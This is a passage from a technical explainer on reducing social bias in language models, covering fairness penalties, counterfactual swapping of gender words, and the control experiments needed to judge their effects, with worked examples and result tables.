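In the debiasing step, they continued training the language model on only the text with sensitive tokens, with the loss

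L = L_LM + λ · L_fairness

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next word of the original text. L_fairness is the penalty, and λ is its weight. This step used a tenth as many updates as pretraining, each on a sixteenth as many sequences, so the model processed 1/160 as many sequences in total. It took 3 to 15 hours, depending on how much of the corpus contained a sensitive token.

### Two kinds of penalty

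To compute the penalty, a program cuts the text off just after a sensitive token and makes a copy with that token swapped for one from another group, so "You are a designer" might become "You are a lawyer". Huang and colleagues compare the model's hidden states for the two versions, because its continuations depend on those states. Ideally, the program would generate many continuations of both versions and compare their sentiment, but doing this at every training step would take far too much computation.

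The embedding penalty is the cosine distance between the two hidden states, each averaged over the last two layers:

L_fairness = 1 − (h · h̃) / (‖h‖ ‖h̃‖)

Here h comes from the original prefix and h̃ from the swapped one. If h = (3, 4) and h̃ = (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 and the penalty is 0.04. With λ = 10 this adds 0.4 to the loss, and with λ = 100 it adds 4. The news model's average prediction loss was about 2.9 per word, so at high λ even a small difference between the hidden states can outweigh the prediction loss in training.

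This penalty reduces all differences between the hidden states, whatever their source. The hidden state for "accountant" reflects any negative associations the word has, but also that accountants work with money, and the penalty reduces both. The sentiment penalty is meant to avoid this. It passes both hidden states through the small sentiment classifier and takes the cosine distance between the classifier's outputs, so a difference that doesn't affect those outputs isn't penalized. Its success depends on how well the classifier separates sentiment from other information.

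Neither penalty guarantees equal continuations. Both act on the top two layers at the sensitive word, but later words in a transformer also draw on the lower layers, so the penalties should be judged by whether the generated text changes.

### How far sentiment bias fell

Each penalty improved both fairness scores for all three attributes on both corpora, and a larger λ usually improved them further. The overall trend was the same with all three sentiment classifiers.

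Huang and colleagues also had people rate some text from the news models. The raters labelled 50 continuations of "You are an accountant, and you" and 50 of the same prompt with "designer". The distance between the two sets of ratings was 0.333 for the original model and 0.056 for a model trained with the sentiment penalty at λ = 100. For "Libya is" and "Iceland is", the distance fell from 0.291 to 0.155.

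The test could not have detected a much larger improvement for accountants and designers, because two samples of 50 from the same distribution differ somewhat by chance. If negative, neutral and positive ratings were equally common, the expected distance between two such samples would be about 0.07, so 0.056 is hard to distinguish from no bias. The remaining gap between Libya and Iceland is well above that level. But each result comes from one pair of words in one template, so neither is a good estimate of the average effect.

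A more general problem with measuring bias by swapping words is that models react to almost any change in a prompt. When Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions for *Compared to What?*, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. With the same kind of baseline, they still found a clear gender effect when models classified biographies as those of professors or nurses, so not every measured gap is noise. Huang and colleagues had no paraphrase baseline, so some of the sentiment gap they measured may have little to do with occupations or countries. This is less of a worry for a gap as large as 0.333 than for small gaps averaged over hundreds of pairs.

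### When the model ignores the word

A model that wrote the same thing about everyone would get perfect fairness scores. To catch this, Huang and colleagues also measured whether the continuations still fit the prompt. Relevance is the percentage of continuations that a separate model rates as similar enough in meaning to the prompt, and it correlated at 0.72 with human judgements. Mentions is the percentage that contain the sensitive token. They also report perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss. A perplexity of 18 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely words.

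The table shows the news model debiased for occupation.

| Penalty | λ | Perplexity | Relevance (%) | Mentions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.9 | 17.9 | 9.9 |
| Embedding | 1 | 17.6 | 12.8 | 5.6 |
| Embedding | 10 | 17.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Embedding | 100 | 18.5 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Sentiment | 10 | 17.6 | 14.5 | 6.4 |
| Sentiment | 100 | 17.7 | 10.8 | 4.5 |
| Sentiment | 1000 | 17.9 | 8.4 | 2.4 |

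With the embedding penalty at λ = 100, relevance falls by two thirds and mentions by four fifths, while perplexity barely changes. The occupation now has little effect on what the model writes. In an extreme example from Huang and colleagues, a model trained at λ = 1000 continued a text about someone starting a new job. With the same random seed, the continuations for "sheriff" and "designer" both began "back for a hiring and replication at the SureStart". The sentiment gap was small because the model wrote almost the same incoherent text for both occupations.

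The Wikipedia model debiased for names shows even more clearly that perplexity can be misleading. With the embedding penalty at λ = 100, the share of continuations that mention the name fell from 53.5% to 0.2%, yet perplexity improved slightly, from 18.9 to 18.6.

Perplexity doesn't reveal the problem because few words in an article depend on any one occupation or name. If ignoring "sheriff" made the correct next word 2.7 times less probable at only 2% of positions, perplexity would rise by just 2%, from 18.0 to 18.4. Articles also tend to repeat the information, since a story about a sheriff will probably mention deputies or an arrest, whereas a template such as "You are a sheriff, and you" offers no other clue. Even when Huang and colleagues computed perplexity on only the articles with a sensitive token, it rose no higher than 18.5.

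Among news models with similar fairness scores, those trained with the sentiment penalty stayed more relevant than those trained with the embedding penalty. Comparing the two penalties at the same λ would be misleading, because the same value doesn't mean the same strength. On the Wikipedia model, the benefit was uneven. At λ = 100, the sentiment penalty left mentions of names almost intact (49.0%, against 0.2% with the embedding penalty), but mentions of occupations fell to 3.4%, about as low as with the embedding penalty.

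Some of the better result for occupations in the human ratings may come from the model making less use of the occupation. The model that nearly closed the gap between accountants and designers mentioned the occupation in 4.5% of continuations, down from 9.9% for the original model. The model that only halved the gap between Libya and Iceland still mentioned the country in 19.6%, down from 23.0%.

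### Differences that a model should keep

Ignoring the word "sheriff" makes a text less useful, but ignoring a group can make an answer wrong. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clothing store that bans headwear for its staff. Which item may it refuse to let a job applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab? The answer is the cap, because US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religion. A model with identical hidden states for "cap" and "hijab" could not work this out.

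Most fairness tests would not reveal the error, because they count any difference between groups as a fault. Wang and colleagues found this in 32 of the 37 language model benchmarks they reviewed. They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which have an answer that depends on the group. When they told three large chat models, in various ways, to be unbiased, the models nearly always got worse at recognising real differences. For example, a model might correctly say that women are overrepresented in an occupation, then deny it when told to be fair. The study used prompts rather than training, but a penalty that pushes a model to treat all groups alike could plausibly have the same effect.

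How serious this is depends on whether a model's bias can be separated from its knowledge about groups. *GKnow* (2026), which studies this question for gender, cites earlier work that found the two entangled, and a test in which debiasing methods impaired factual knowledge of gender. Shan and Mueller (2025) report more encouraging results in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. They switched off selected internal features of Gemma-2-9B while it was running, which reduced racial and gender stereotypes about professions and left the model able to recognise the groups from people's names. For stereotypes about education, however, removing one kind of feature made bias worse. Their results suggest that a precise enough intervention can remove some stereotypes without removing knowledge about the groups. They don't show that training with a penalty is that precise, and the sheriff example suggests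 that the embedding penalty is not.

### What the experiment leaves open

Huang and colleagues show that training on selected text with a penalty reduces sentiment bias, but not how much the selection contributes. To check that the improvement didn't come from longer training, they trained the original models on ordinary text for the same number of extra steps and found no significant change in fairness or perplexity. To measure the selection's contribution, they would also have needed to train on the selected text without the penalty (λ = 0).

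The results at different values of λ partly separate the effect of the penalty from that of the subset. All of them use the same text, so when a higher λ lowers bias further, the penalty must be responsible. The cause of the change between the original model and the lowest λ remains unclear. On the Wikipedia model, for instance, relevance for occupations fell from 40.3% to 24.4% with the embedding penalty at λ = 1, then hardly moved, reaching 23.7% at λ = 100. Some of that first drop could come from the subset. With the sentiment penalty at λ = 1, relevance was 32.4%, so unless that penalty raises relevance, the subset accounts for at most about half of the drop.

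They also did not apply the penalty while training on the full corpus. Text without sensitive tokens adds nothing to the penalty but might help the model keep its other abilities, and the experiment can't show whether leaving that text out does harm.

They also did not test a model debiased for one attribute on another. They trained each model for countries, occupations or names, and report its bias only on that attribute. Their templates would have allowed at least one such check. Two occupation templates differ only in whether the person with the new job is "my wife" or "my husband", so comparing them would show whether debiasing for occupation had changed gender bias. They report only comparisons between occupations, and leave work on several attributes to the future. Another weakness of the name models is that the list of female names includes "Asia" and "Diamond", which would also match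 text about the continent and the gem.

### Penalising the stereotyped word instead

Swapping gender words doesn't change a sentence such as "The nurse was tired", which contains none. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, designed a penalty that can use such sentences. The penalty reduces the association between gender words and target words, which are mostly occupations that ought to be neutral. From a corpus of news commentary, they extracted 34,148 sentences with a target word, 42,489 with a masculine word and 11,023 with a feminine word.

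For a target word t in a sentence x and a gender word a, the penalty is

(v(a) · E(t, x))²

where E(t, x) is the hidden state of the target word and v(a) is the average hidden state of the gender word over all its sentences. The penalty is zero when the two vectors are at right angles. If v("she") = (1, 0) and the hidden state of "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8), the penalty is 0.6² = 0.36, and training would push "nurse" towards (0, 1). A second term in the loss keeps the hidden states in sentences with gender words close to their original values, so that "she" continues to mean "she". The method needs no counterfactual pairs.

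Kaneko and Bollegala applied the penalty either to the hidden state of the target word alone (token level) or to the hidden states of every word in the sentence (sentence level). Applying it at token level across all layers worked best overall. In BERT, the sentence-level version across all layers lowered the average score on five language-understanding tasks from 75.8 to 69.9, while the token-level version lowered it only to 74.9.

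In a control experiment, the target and gender words were picked at random from the combined lists. The table compares this control with the token-level method. The bias columns show how many of three SEAT tests detected significant gender bias.

| Model | Bias: original | Bias: debiased | Bias: random words | Tasks: original | Tasks: debiased | Tasks: random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
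| BERT | 2 | 2 | 1 | 75.8 | 74.9 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa | 3 | 1 | 3 | 80.6 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| ALBERT | 2 | 0 | 2 | 79.2 | 67.5 | 66.7 |
| DistilBERT | 2 | 1 | 2 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| ELECTRA | 1 | 0 | 2 | 72.0 | 73.6 | 72.6 |

Kaneko and Bollegala conclude that one has to choose the target words carefully. The bias columns support this for every model except BERT. But random words also helped in another test, where BERT had to judge whether a statement about someone in a given occupation implies the same statement about a man or a woman. The right answer is always "neutral", and its average probability rose from 82.3% to 87.8% with the proper words and to 85.8% with random ones, almost two thirds of the improvement. One reason may be that the random words still came from lists of gendered and stereotyped words, which made them a milder control than words from the whole dictionary would have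 been.

RoBERTa's and ALBERT's task scores fell by about 12 points with the intended words and slightly more with random ones, so these large losses have little to do with gender. The random-word control supports Kaneko and Bollegala's suspicion that these two models are especially sensitive to fine-tuning. It also casts some doubt on the apparent fall in RoBERTa's bias. With random words, the effect sizes on two of its three SEAT tests still fell by more than 60%, so some of the lower bias score may reflect damage to the model.

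*Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning BERT for fairness also altered its representations of neutral phrases. More fine-tuning data led to more forgetting and worse results on a sentiment task. Adding neutral text, or penalising changes to the model's original predictions, reduced this damage only to a limited extent.

### Matching predictions across prompts

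A penalty on hidden states is an indirect way to equalise what a model writes. A more recent approach compares the model's predictions directly. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses generated training examples instead of text from a corpus. Another language model fills in six templates to make prompts about social situations, and the model being debiased supplies demographic terms that it associates with those situations. A program then builds sets of prompts that are identical except for the demographic term.

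For a set of n prompts, the loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions:

L_JSD = (1/n) · Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ m)

Here pᵢ is the distribution over next words for prompt i, m is the average of these distributions, and KL(p ‖ m), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p · ln(p/m) over all words. Suppose a model completes a sentence about a woman in a hospital with "nurse" 80% of the time and "doctor" 20%, and has the opposite split for a man. The average is 50% for each word, and the loss is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.193. If training narrows the splits to 60–40 and 40–60, the loss drops to about 0.020.

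Unlike Huang and colleagues' penalty, this loss can compare more than two groups at once. But it measures only whether the predictions are equal and has no term for predicting real text. It would be zero even if the model predicted "nurse" 90% of the time for both men and women, or the same nonsense for both. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't separate harmful stereotypes from harmless knowledge, such as Christians being more likely than others to be in a church.

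Matching the next word is also a weak constraint on long answers. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, added a similar penalty to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers rather than from existing text. The penalty worked well on tests with fixed options but much less well on open-ended answers. The model began its descriptions of a male and a female change-management executive's role in much the same way, but only the woman's role came to include championing gender inclusion. The penalty averages over every word of an answer, so it can stay small even if a few words take the answer in a different direction.

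Demir and colleagues also tried to preserve differences between answers where the group should matter. They labelled 2,582 pairs of prompts by whether the group should affect the answer. The group should not matter in 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, and should matter in 379, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers. Either approach was acceptable in the remaining 466. They then applied two other fairness methods, which compare the scores of answers instead of their wording, only to the pairs where the group should not matter. Answers to the other prompts stayed about as good as before. However, on multiple-choice questions where the group should change the answer, the stronger of the two methods still did worse than training with no fairness method.

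## Training on selected sentences with the group terms swapped

Developers can swap the group terms in the selected sentences and continue ordinary training on the result, without changing the loss. This is simpler than adding a fairness penalty, but the effect depends on the choice of sentences and the direction of the swaps. Training on the same sentences without swaps can change a model's bias scores about as much, so the effect of swapping is easy to misjudge.

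### One-sided and two-sided swapping

Researchers use "one-sided" for two different procedures. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, use it for training on the swapped sentences alone, and "two-sided" for training on both the originals and the swapped copies. Görge and colleagues use "one-sided" for replacing the more frequent group's words with the less frequent group's, but never the reverse. The table shows these procedures and two variants applied to an invented corpus of 300 sentences, each with one occupation and one pronoun.

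| Training text | Nurse: she / he | Engineer: she / he | Total: she / he |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 / 20 | 10 / 190 | 90 / 210 |
| Originals plus swapped copies | 100 / 100 | 200 / 200 | 300 / 300 |
| Swapped copies only | 20 / 80 | 190 / 10 | 210 / 90 |
| Random half of all sentences swapped | 50 / 50 | 100 / 100 | 150 / 150 |
| Half of the "he" sentences changed to "she" | 90 / 10 | 105 / 95 | 195 / 105 |
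| Just enough "he" sentences changed to balance the total | 86 / 14 | 64 / 136 | 150 / 150 |

Two-sided swapping balances the genders for every occupation, whatever the original counts, because it adds a gender-swapped copy of each sentence. It also doubles the amount of gendered text, which is why Görge and colleagues avoided it. Swapping the terms in a random half of the sentences, in both directions, gives the same balance without the extra text. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* calls this variant counterfactual data substitution.

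The methods in the last two rows change only male sentences, so they can reduce the association between engineers and men, but they strengthen the one between nurses and women because some of the few male nurses become female. Balancing the total counts of "she" and "he" doesn't solve this. In the last row the two words are equally common, yet 86% of the nurses are women and 68% of the engineers are men.

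Training on swapped copies alone reverses both stereotypes in the text. This can offset a pattern the model has already learned, but it can also push the model past neutrality. Webster and colleagues found that it changed their bias measures more than two-sided swapping did, but sometimes overcorrected, so that occupations became associated with the opposite gender. However, the two methods are hard to compare from their results because they used swapped copies alone to continue training finished models, and two-sided swapping to train new models from scratch.

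The two-sided version of BERT-large showed less gender bias than the original on two tests but not on a third. In the first, the model rates how similar "A man is walking" is to "A nurse is walking", then does the same with "A woman is walking". The correlation between the gap in the ratings and the share of women in the occupation fell from 0.56 to 0.06. In coreference resolution, a similar correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.25. But when the model classified real biographies by occupation, the measure of gender bias went from 0.29 to 0.32, which is within the variation between runs. Accuracy on all three tasks stayed within about a point of the original model's.

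### Swaps that break grammar or facts

Swapping pronouns requires some grammatical analysis, because "her" corresponds to "his" when it is possessive and "him" when it is not. The method in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018), an early description of counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), uses part-of-speech information to choose between them. It also leaves a gendered word unchanged if the word refers to the same person as a proper name, so that "Queen Elizabeth" does not become "King Elizabeth".

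Real text has many sentences that such rules don't cover. Görge and colleagues give examples from their corpus. In one news sentence, a billionaire investor "says he has enough backing" for a plan to split California into six states. The swap changes "he" to "she", which is grammatical but false if the investor is a man. In another, the Lutheran Federal Credit Union becomes the "satsangi federal credit union". A former player's remark about fans, "especially the kids", becomes "especially the over-70s".

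Gender is the easiest of the three attributes to swap because English marks it in pronouns, even when it has nothing to do with the subject. "The engineer said she would review the code" works equally well with "he". Writers rarely mention someone's age or religion unless it matters, so the rest of the sentence often depends on that detail. Religion and age also lack neat pairs of words like "he" and "she". "Catholic", for example, could become any of dozens of words for four other religions.

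To reduce these errors, Görge and colleagues developed a version of swapping that takes grammar and context into account. It first skips any sentence that contains a year or a political or historical keyword, such as "president", "war" or "died". It then estimates how many sentences it must change to balance the groups. A language model picks the replacement word 80% of the time; otherwise, the program picks one at random for variety. Finally, a language model checks whether the new sentence is grammatical and factually sound.

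The table compares this method with plain swapping. The imbalance score is the demographic representation score, which is 0 when all groups are equally frequent. For the last column, one person judged 100 sentences for each method and attribute.

| Attribute | Method | Sentences changed | Imbalance, before → after | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Plain | 190,000 (38%) | 0.216 → 0.121 | 40% |
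| Gender | Grammar-aware | 80,000 (16%) | 0.216 → 0.080 | 77% |
| Age | Plain | 18,000 (34%) | 0.355 → 0.054 | 23% |
| Age | Grammar-aware | 1,300 (2%) | 0.355 → 0.334 | 78% |
| Religion | Plain | 6,100 (30%) | 0.409 → 0.217 | 6% |
| Religion | Grammar-aware | 1,200 (6%) | 0.409 → 0.378 | 46% |

Plain swapping of religious terms was almost always wrong. The grammar-aware figures are harder to interpret because they also count a decision as correct when the method rightly left a sentence unchanged. For age, the method changed only 2% of the sentences, so unchanged sentences probably account for much of its 78% accuracy. The method therefore barely reduced the imbalance for age or religion.

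The language model's judgement is also imperfect. It accepted the swaps for the investor and the credit union (which became "jewish" instead of "satsangi"). The instructions also contain a doubtful example, which gives the singular "Buddhist" as the best replacement for "Christians" in "The Christians gathered for worship".

Skipping political sentences prevents the program from creating references to female presidents who never existed, but it also leaves the original pronouns in sentences about presidents, senators and governors. If most of these sentences are about men, the training text still associates political office with men.

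### From a web corpus to three fine-tuned models

Görge and colleagues then tested whether this kind of cleaned text makes models less biased. They prepared debiased text for gender, age and religion but trained models only on the gender version, which started from the 509,658 sentences they had flagged with their gender list.

Before swapping the group terms, the researchers removed strongly stereotyped sentences. A small language model flagged possible stereotypes, and a larger one described each flagged sentence, for example whether it was about a whole group or one person, and a lasting trait or a single action. A regression model combined these features into a score from 0 to 1, and the program deleted sentences that scored above about 0.63. A claim that men care only about sex scored 0.86. But "he's a muslim somali immigrant", which states no stereotype, also exceeded the cutoff, with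 a score of 0.72.

The two steps together were 80% accurate on 134 hand-labelled sentences from the corpus, compared with 69% for the first step alone. The first step had reached 93% on a cleaned-up set of StereoSet items, so artificial examples again made the task look easier than it is. For gender, the filter removed 13,452 sentences, or 2.6% of the total.

They fine-tuned three models, Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to selected weight matrices:

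W′ = W + BA

Here W is the original matrix, and B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. Görge and colleagues used a rank of 16, so B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. They chose LoRA partly because it tends to preserve a model's existing abilities better than full fine-tuning. Training ran for ten passes over about 18.7 million tokens.

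### The control with unaltered text

As a control, Görge and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on a similar number of gender sentences from the same corpus, without filtering or swapping anything. If the filtering and swapping are what reduce bias, the debiased text should reduce it more than this unaltered text does.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. RedditBias measures the difference between how well a model predicts sentences about a group and how well it predicts the same sentences about the majority group, reported as a t-value. The BBQ score is for ambiguous questions about gender that the model answers in its own words. HONEST measures how often a model completes a sentence about a group with something hurtful. HellaSwag tests general ability by having the model pick the most plausible continuation of a scene.

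| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | RedditBias (ideal 0) | BBQ (ideal 0) | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50%) | HONEST (lower is better) | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | −4.75 | 0.112 | 64.1% | 0.147 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned, unaltered text | −1.16 | 0.016 | 60.3% | 0.124 | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned, plain swapping | −1.41 | 0.056 | 63.1% | 0.117 | 54.0% |
| Fine-tuned, grammar-aware swapping | −1.55 | 0.077 | 62.5% | 0.121 | 54.6% |

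Compared with the untouched model, both debiased versions look like a success, since all four bias scores improved. But the unaltered text improved them too, and on three of the four it did better than either debiased set. One can split the total change into two parts:

debiased − untouched = (unaltered − untouched) + (debiased − unaltered)

For RedditBias with grammar-aware swapping, this gives 3.20 = 3.59 − 0.39. Fine-tuning on ordinary gender sentences moved the score 3.59 towards zero, and the filtering and swapping moved it back by 0.39.

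These scores do not show that the debiasing made the model more biased, however. A t-value between about −2 and 2 is not statistically significant, so the three fine-tuned scores are all compatible with no bias on this test. Before fine-tuning, the two smaller models already scored −1.42 and −1.24, which left little bias for RedditBias to detect. Görge and colleagues also report only one score per model, so readers can't tell how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

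The smaller models' results on the other tests are mixed. For Llama 3.2 1B, the BBQ score fell from 0.112 to 0.065 with unaltered text, and to 0.059 and 0.050 with the two debiased sets, so most of the improvement again came from fine-tuning itself. (Before fine-tuning, the two Llama models have identical BBQ scores to four decimal places, which could be a copying error.) CrowS-Pairs provides the strongest evidence for debiasing. Unaltered text raised Llama 3.2 1B's score slightly, from 63.8% to 64.4%, while the debiased sets lowered it to 61.3% and 61.6%. But all the CrowS-Pairs scores are multiples of 1/320, which suggests about 320 items, so this advantage of about three points amounts to only nine or ten items.

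It is unclear why unaltered text would lower bias scores. The model may become worse at the test material. Llama 3.1 8B lost about six points on HellaSwag after fine-tuning on news, web and Wikipedia sentences, and it may also have become less consistent at predicting casual Reddit comments. A t-value divides the average difference by a measure of how much individual sentences vary, so more variation would bring it closer to zero even if the average difference stayed the same. Görge and colleagues did not test this explanation.

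Huang and colleagues, whose fairness penalty the previous section covers, also trained their models further on ordinary text and saw no significant change in fairness. This may be because the models had already been trained on the same corpus, so the text was not new to them. By contrast, a developer who fine-tunes someone else's model on a new corpus changes the topics, style and mix of sources at once.

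Every fine-tuned version of both Llama models lost accuracy on HellaSwag, but the losses were about the same with and without debiasing, which bears on the common complaint that debiasing makes models less capable. Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy barely changed under any condition. The broken sentences produced by plain swapping did no extra harm on this test.

Studies that compare a debiased model only with the original model can't separate these effects. Görge and colleagues say this is the usual comparison, and newer work still uses it. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* fine-tuned five models on news commentary with the gender words swapped. GPT-2's StereoSet stereotype score improved from 63.2 to 57.3, but its language modelling score fell from 77.5 to 69.6. BERT's stereotype score improved only from 60.0 to 58.6, while its language modelling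 score fell from 79.9 to 68.4.

The paper attributes the loss to unnatural swapped sentences. BERT's language modelling score recovered to 78.7 when a larger language model rewrote them with more context, so the training text clearly affects the score. But the study did not train a model on the original commentary, which might have caused some of the same loss. Without that comparison, it is also unclear how much of the reduction in stereotype scores comes from swapping.

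### Overcorrection towards women

The debiased text had one effect that the unaltered text didn't. Görge and colleagues had each model complete prompts such as "The nurse is a" and "The engineer is a" 100 times for each of 20 occupations, ten stereotypically female and ten stereotypically male. They counted male and female words separately for each set of ten. With two genders, the imbalance score is how far either gender's share of the gendered words is from 50%, so 0.290 towards male means that 79% of them were male.

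For Llama 3.1 8B, plain swapping changed the bias for male-stereotyped jobs from 0.290 towards men to 0.138 towards women. For female-stereotyped jobs, it increased the existing bias towards women from 0.211 to 0.349. The table converts the scores for all three models into the percentage of gendered words that were female, where 50 is ideal.

| Model | Jobs | Untouched | Unaltered text | Plain swapping | Grammar-aware swapping |
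|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Female-stereotyped | 78 | 85 | 98 | 95 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Male-stereotyped | 36 | 29 | 85 | 65 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Female-stereotyped | 73 | 72 | 88 | 87 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Male-stereotyped | 25 | 19 | 59 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Female-stereotyped | 71 | 60 | 85 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Male-stereotyped | 21 | 20 | 64 | 47 |

This pattern matches the invented nurse and engineer counts. Changing half of the "he" sentences raised the female share for engineers from 5% to 52.5%, but for nurses only from 80% to 90%, because few of the nurse sentences used "he". In the real models, plain swapping likewise moved both kinds of job towards women, and male-stereotyped jobs moved much further. Görge and colleagues also attribute the difference to their method, which made counterfactuals in only one direction, so nothing in the text weakened the association between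 women and jobs such as nursing.

Only the male-stereotyped jobs moved past neutrality. The female-stereotyped jobs started out biased towards women and became more so. Görge and colleagues call both changes overcorrection, although the second is a different failure. Averaging over all 20 occupations would have hidden part of the original models' bias, because the two stereotypes point in opposite directions and partly cancel out.

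Plain swapping probably also overshot in the training text. Changing about 178,000 male words to female ones would have balanced the corpus, but plain swapping changed at least one word in each of 189,667 sentences. The remaining imbalance of 0.121 therefore almost certainly means that about 62% of the gendered words were now female. The score measures only the size of the imbalance, not which gender is in the majority, so the fall from 0.216 to 0.121 looks like progress towards balance even though the majority changed from male to female.

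Grammar-aware swapping changed far fewer sentences and had a milder effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, male-stereotyped jobs ended almost neutral, at 0.026 towards male, and female-stereotyped jobs ended at 0.245 towards female. The second score is slightly above the untouched model's 0.211 and well above the 0.100 of the control, which was fine-tuned on unaltered text. Compared with the control, debiasing increased the female share for these jobs from 60% to 74%.

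The smaller models did worse. With grammar-aware swapping, Qwen3-0.6B used female words in 65% of its completions for male-stereotyped jobs and 95% of those for female-stereotyped jobs.

This test is more sensitive than the standard benchmarks, but it covers only 20 short prompts and one kind of stereotype. It also counts only completions that contain a gendered word. If fine-tuning made a model complete "The nurse is a" with a description of the job instead of "woman", the share could stay the same even though the model mentioned gender less often.

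Görge and colleagues also tried removing gender from the text. They fine-tuned the models on an existing version of the corpus that replaces gendered terms with neutral ones and "he" and "she" with singular "they". In Llama 3.1 8B, the female share fell to 55% for female-stereotyped jobs but stayed at 23% for male-stereotyped ones. This avoided the extra bias towards women but did little to reduce the stereotype about male-stereotyped jobs, which swapping had reduced most.

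### The corpus can point in the wrong direction

Görge and colleagues replaced male words with female ones because the corpus mentioned men more often than women. But the model had already been pretrained on other text, and may have been biased toward women before this training.

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found such a case in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. They asked the model to write stories about workers but didn't specify the workers' gender. In preliminary tests on 84 occupations, the share of workers the pretrained model made women was higher than the share in US labour statistics for nearly every occupation.

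Further training increased this tendency. In the main test, which covered 15 occupations, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times the pretrained model's after fine-tuning on instructions, and 3.14 times after two more training stages. For an occupation where the pretrained model wrote about men and women equally often, the latter increase would make 76% of the characters women. Differences between occupations remained, so adding more women did not remove the stereotypes. Changing male words to female ones in the training text could push such a model even further from neutrality.

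A developer could not have predicted this from the instruction data. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, which Gadhia and colleagues consider too little to explain the shift. For most of the 15 occupations, mentions in the data referred mainly to men. A rule based on the total word count would change female words to male ones, while one based on the occupation mentions would do the opposite, and neither accounts for what the model already does. A developer would need to measure the model's bias for each occupation before choosing which sentences to swap.

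### Controls in earlier work

The survey by Meade and colleagues allows a useful comparison, though it wasn't designed for it. They tested both CDA on Wikipedia sentences and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. For the dropout method, they also trained the models further on Wikipedia, but without swaps and with more dropout than usual. The table compares the two methods for GPT-2. The ideal score is 0 for SEAT and 50 for the other two tests.

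| Attribute | Test | Untouched | CDA | Dropout, no swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | SEAT | 0.113 | 0.480 | 0.476 |
| Gender | StereoSet | 62.65 | 64.02 | 63.35 |
| Gender | CrowS-Pairs | 56.87 | 56.87 | 57.63 |
| Race | SEAT | 0.448 | 0.139 | 0.162 |
| Race | StereoSet | 58.90 | 57.31 | 57.50 |
| Race | CrowS-Pairs | 59.69 | 60.66 | 60.47 |
| Religion | SEAT | 0.376 | 0.138 | 0.134 |
| Religion | StereoSet | 63.26 | 63.55 | 64.17 |
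| Religion | CrowS-Pairs | 62.86 | 51.43 | 52.38 |

The two methods gave almost the same results on every test, whether the bias score improved or worsened. CDA's most impressive result was the fall in the CrowS-Pairs religion score from 62.86 to 51.43, but the model trained without swaps did worse by only one of the 105 religion items. Much of the change in GPT-2 therefore probably came from the extra training on Wikipedia.

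Dropout isn't a perfect control, because Webster and colleagues had proposed it as a debiasing method. They suspected that it interrupts the learning of associations between words. The similar results could mean that dropout and swapping happen to work equally well, but it would be odd for them also to worsen GPT-2's gender scores by such similar amounts. The two methods differed more for BERT. On CrowS-Pairs, swapping did better for race (56.7 against 59.0), and dropout did better for religion (55.2 against 60.0).

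Webster and colleagues ran a closer control with first names. They continued training BERT-large on text in which they had replaced names beginning with A to M, then counted how many of the model's suggested words in a set of templates depended significantly on whether the name was male or female. The average fell from 3.9 per template to 2.6 when the new name had the opposite gender ("Maria" to "Adam") and to 2.5 when it had the same gender ("Maria" to "Anna"), so the improvement can't have come from reversing the gender. Choosing the new name's gender at random worked best, with an average of 1.2, which fits the advantage of swapping in both directions.

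Other researchers have combined debiasing with fine-tuning for a downstream task. Ghanbarzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Gender-tuning*, hid the gender words in each training example and had a language model fill the gaps. A classifier then had to give the altered example its original label, for instance "positive" for a film review. Training minimised a weighted sum of both losses:

L = α · L_fill + (1 − α) · L_task

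L_fill is the loss for predicting the hidden words, L_task is the loss for classifying the altered example, and α sets the balance between them. This method is looser than swapping because the language model can fill in any word. In a sample of 300 examples, it filled in a neutral word 46% of the time, the original word 29% of the time, and a word of the opposite gender only 17% of the time.

Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues repeated the training with a random 5% of words hidden instead of the gender words, to test whether the choice of words mattered. The table gives BERT's average SEAT effect size on three tasks: judging film reviews, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and judging whether a passage answers a question.

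| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random words hidden | Gender words hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
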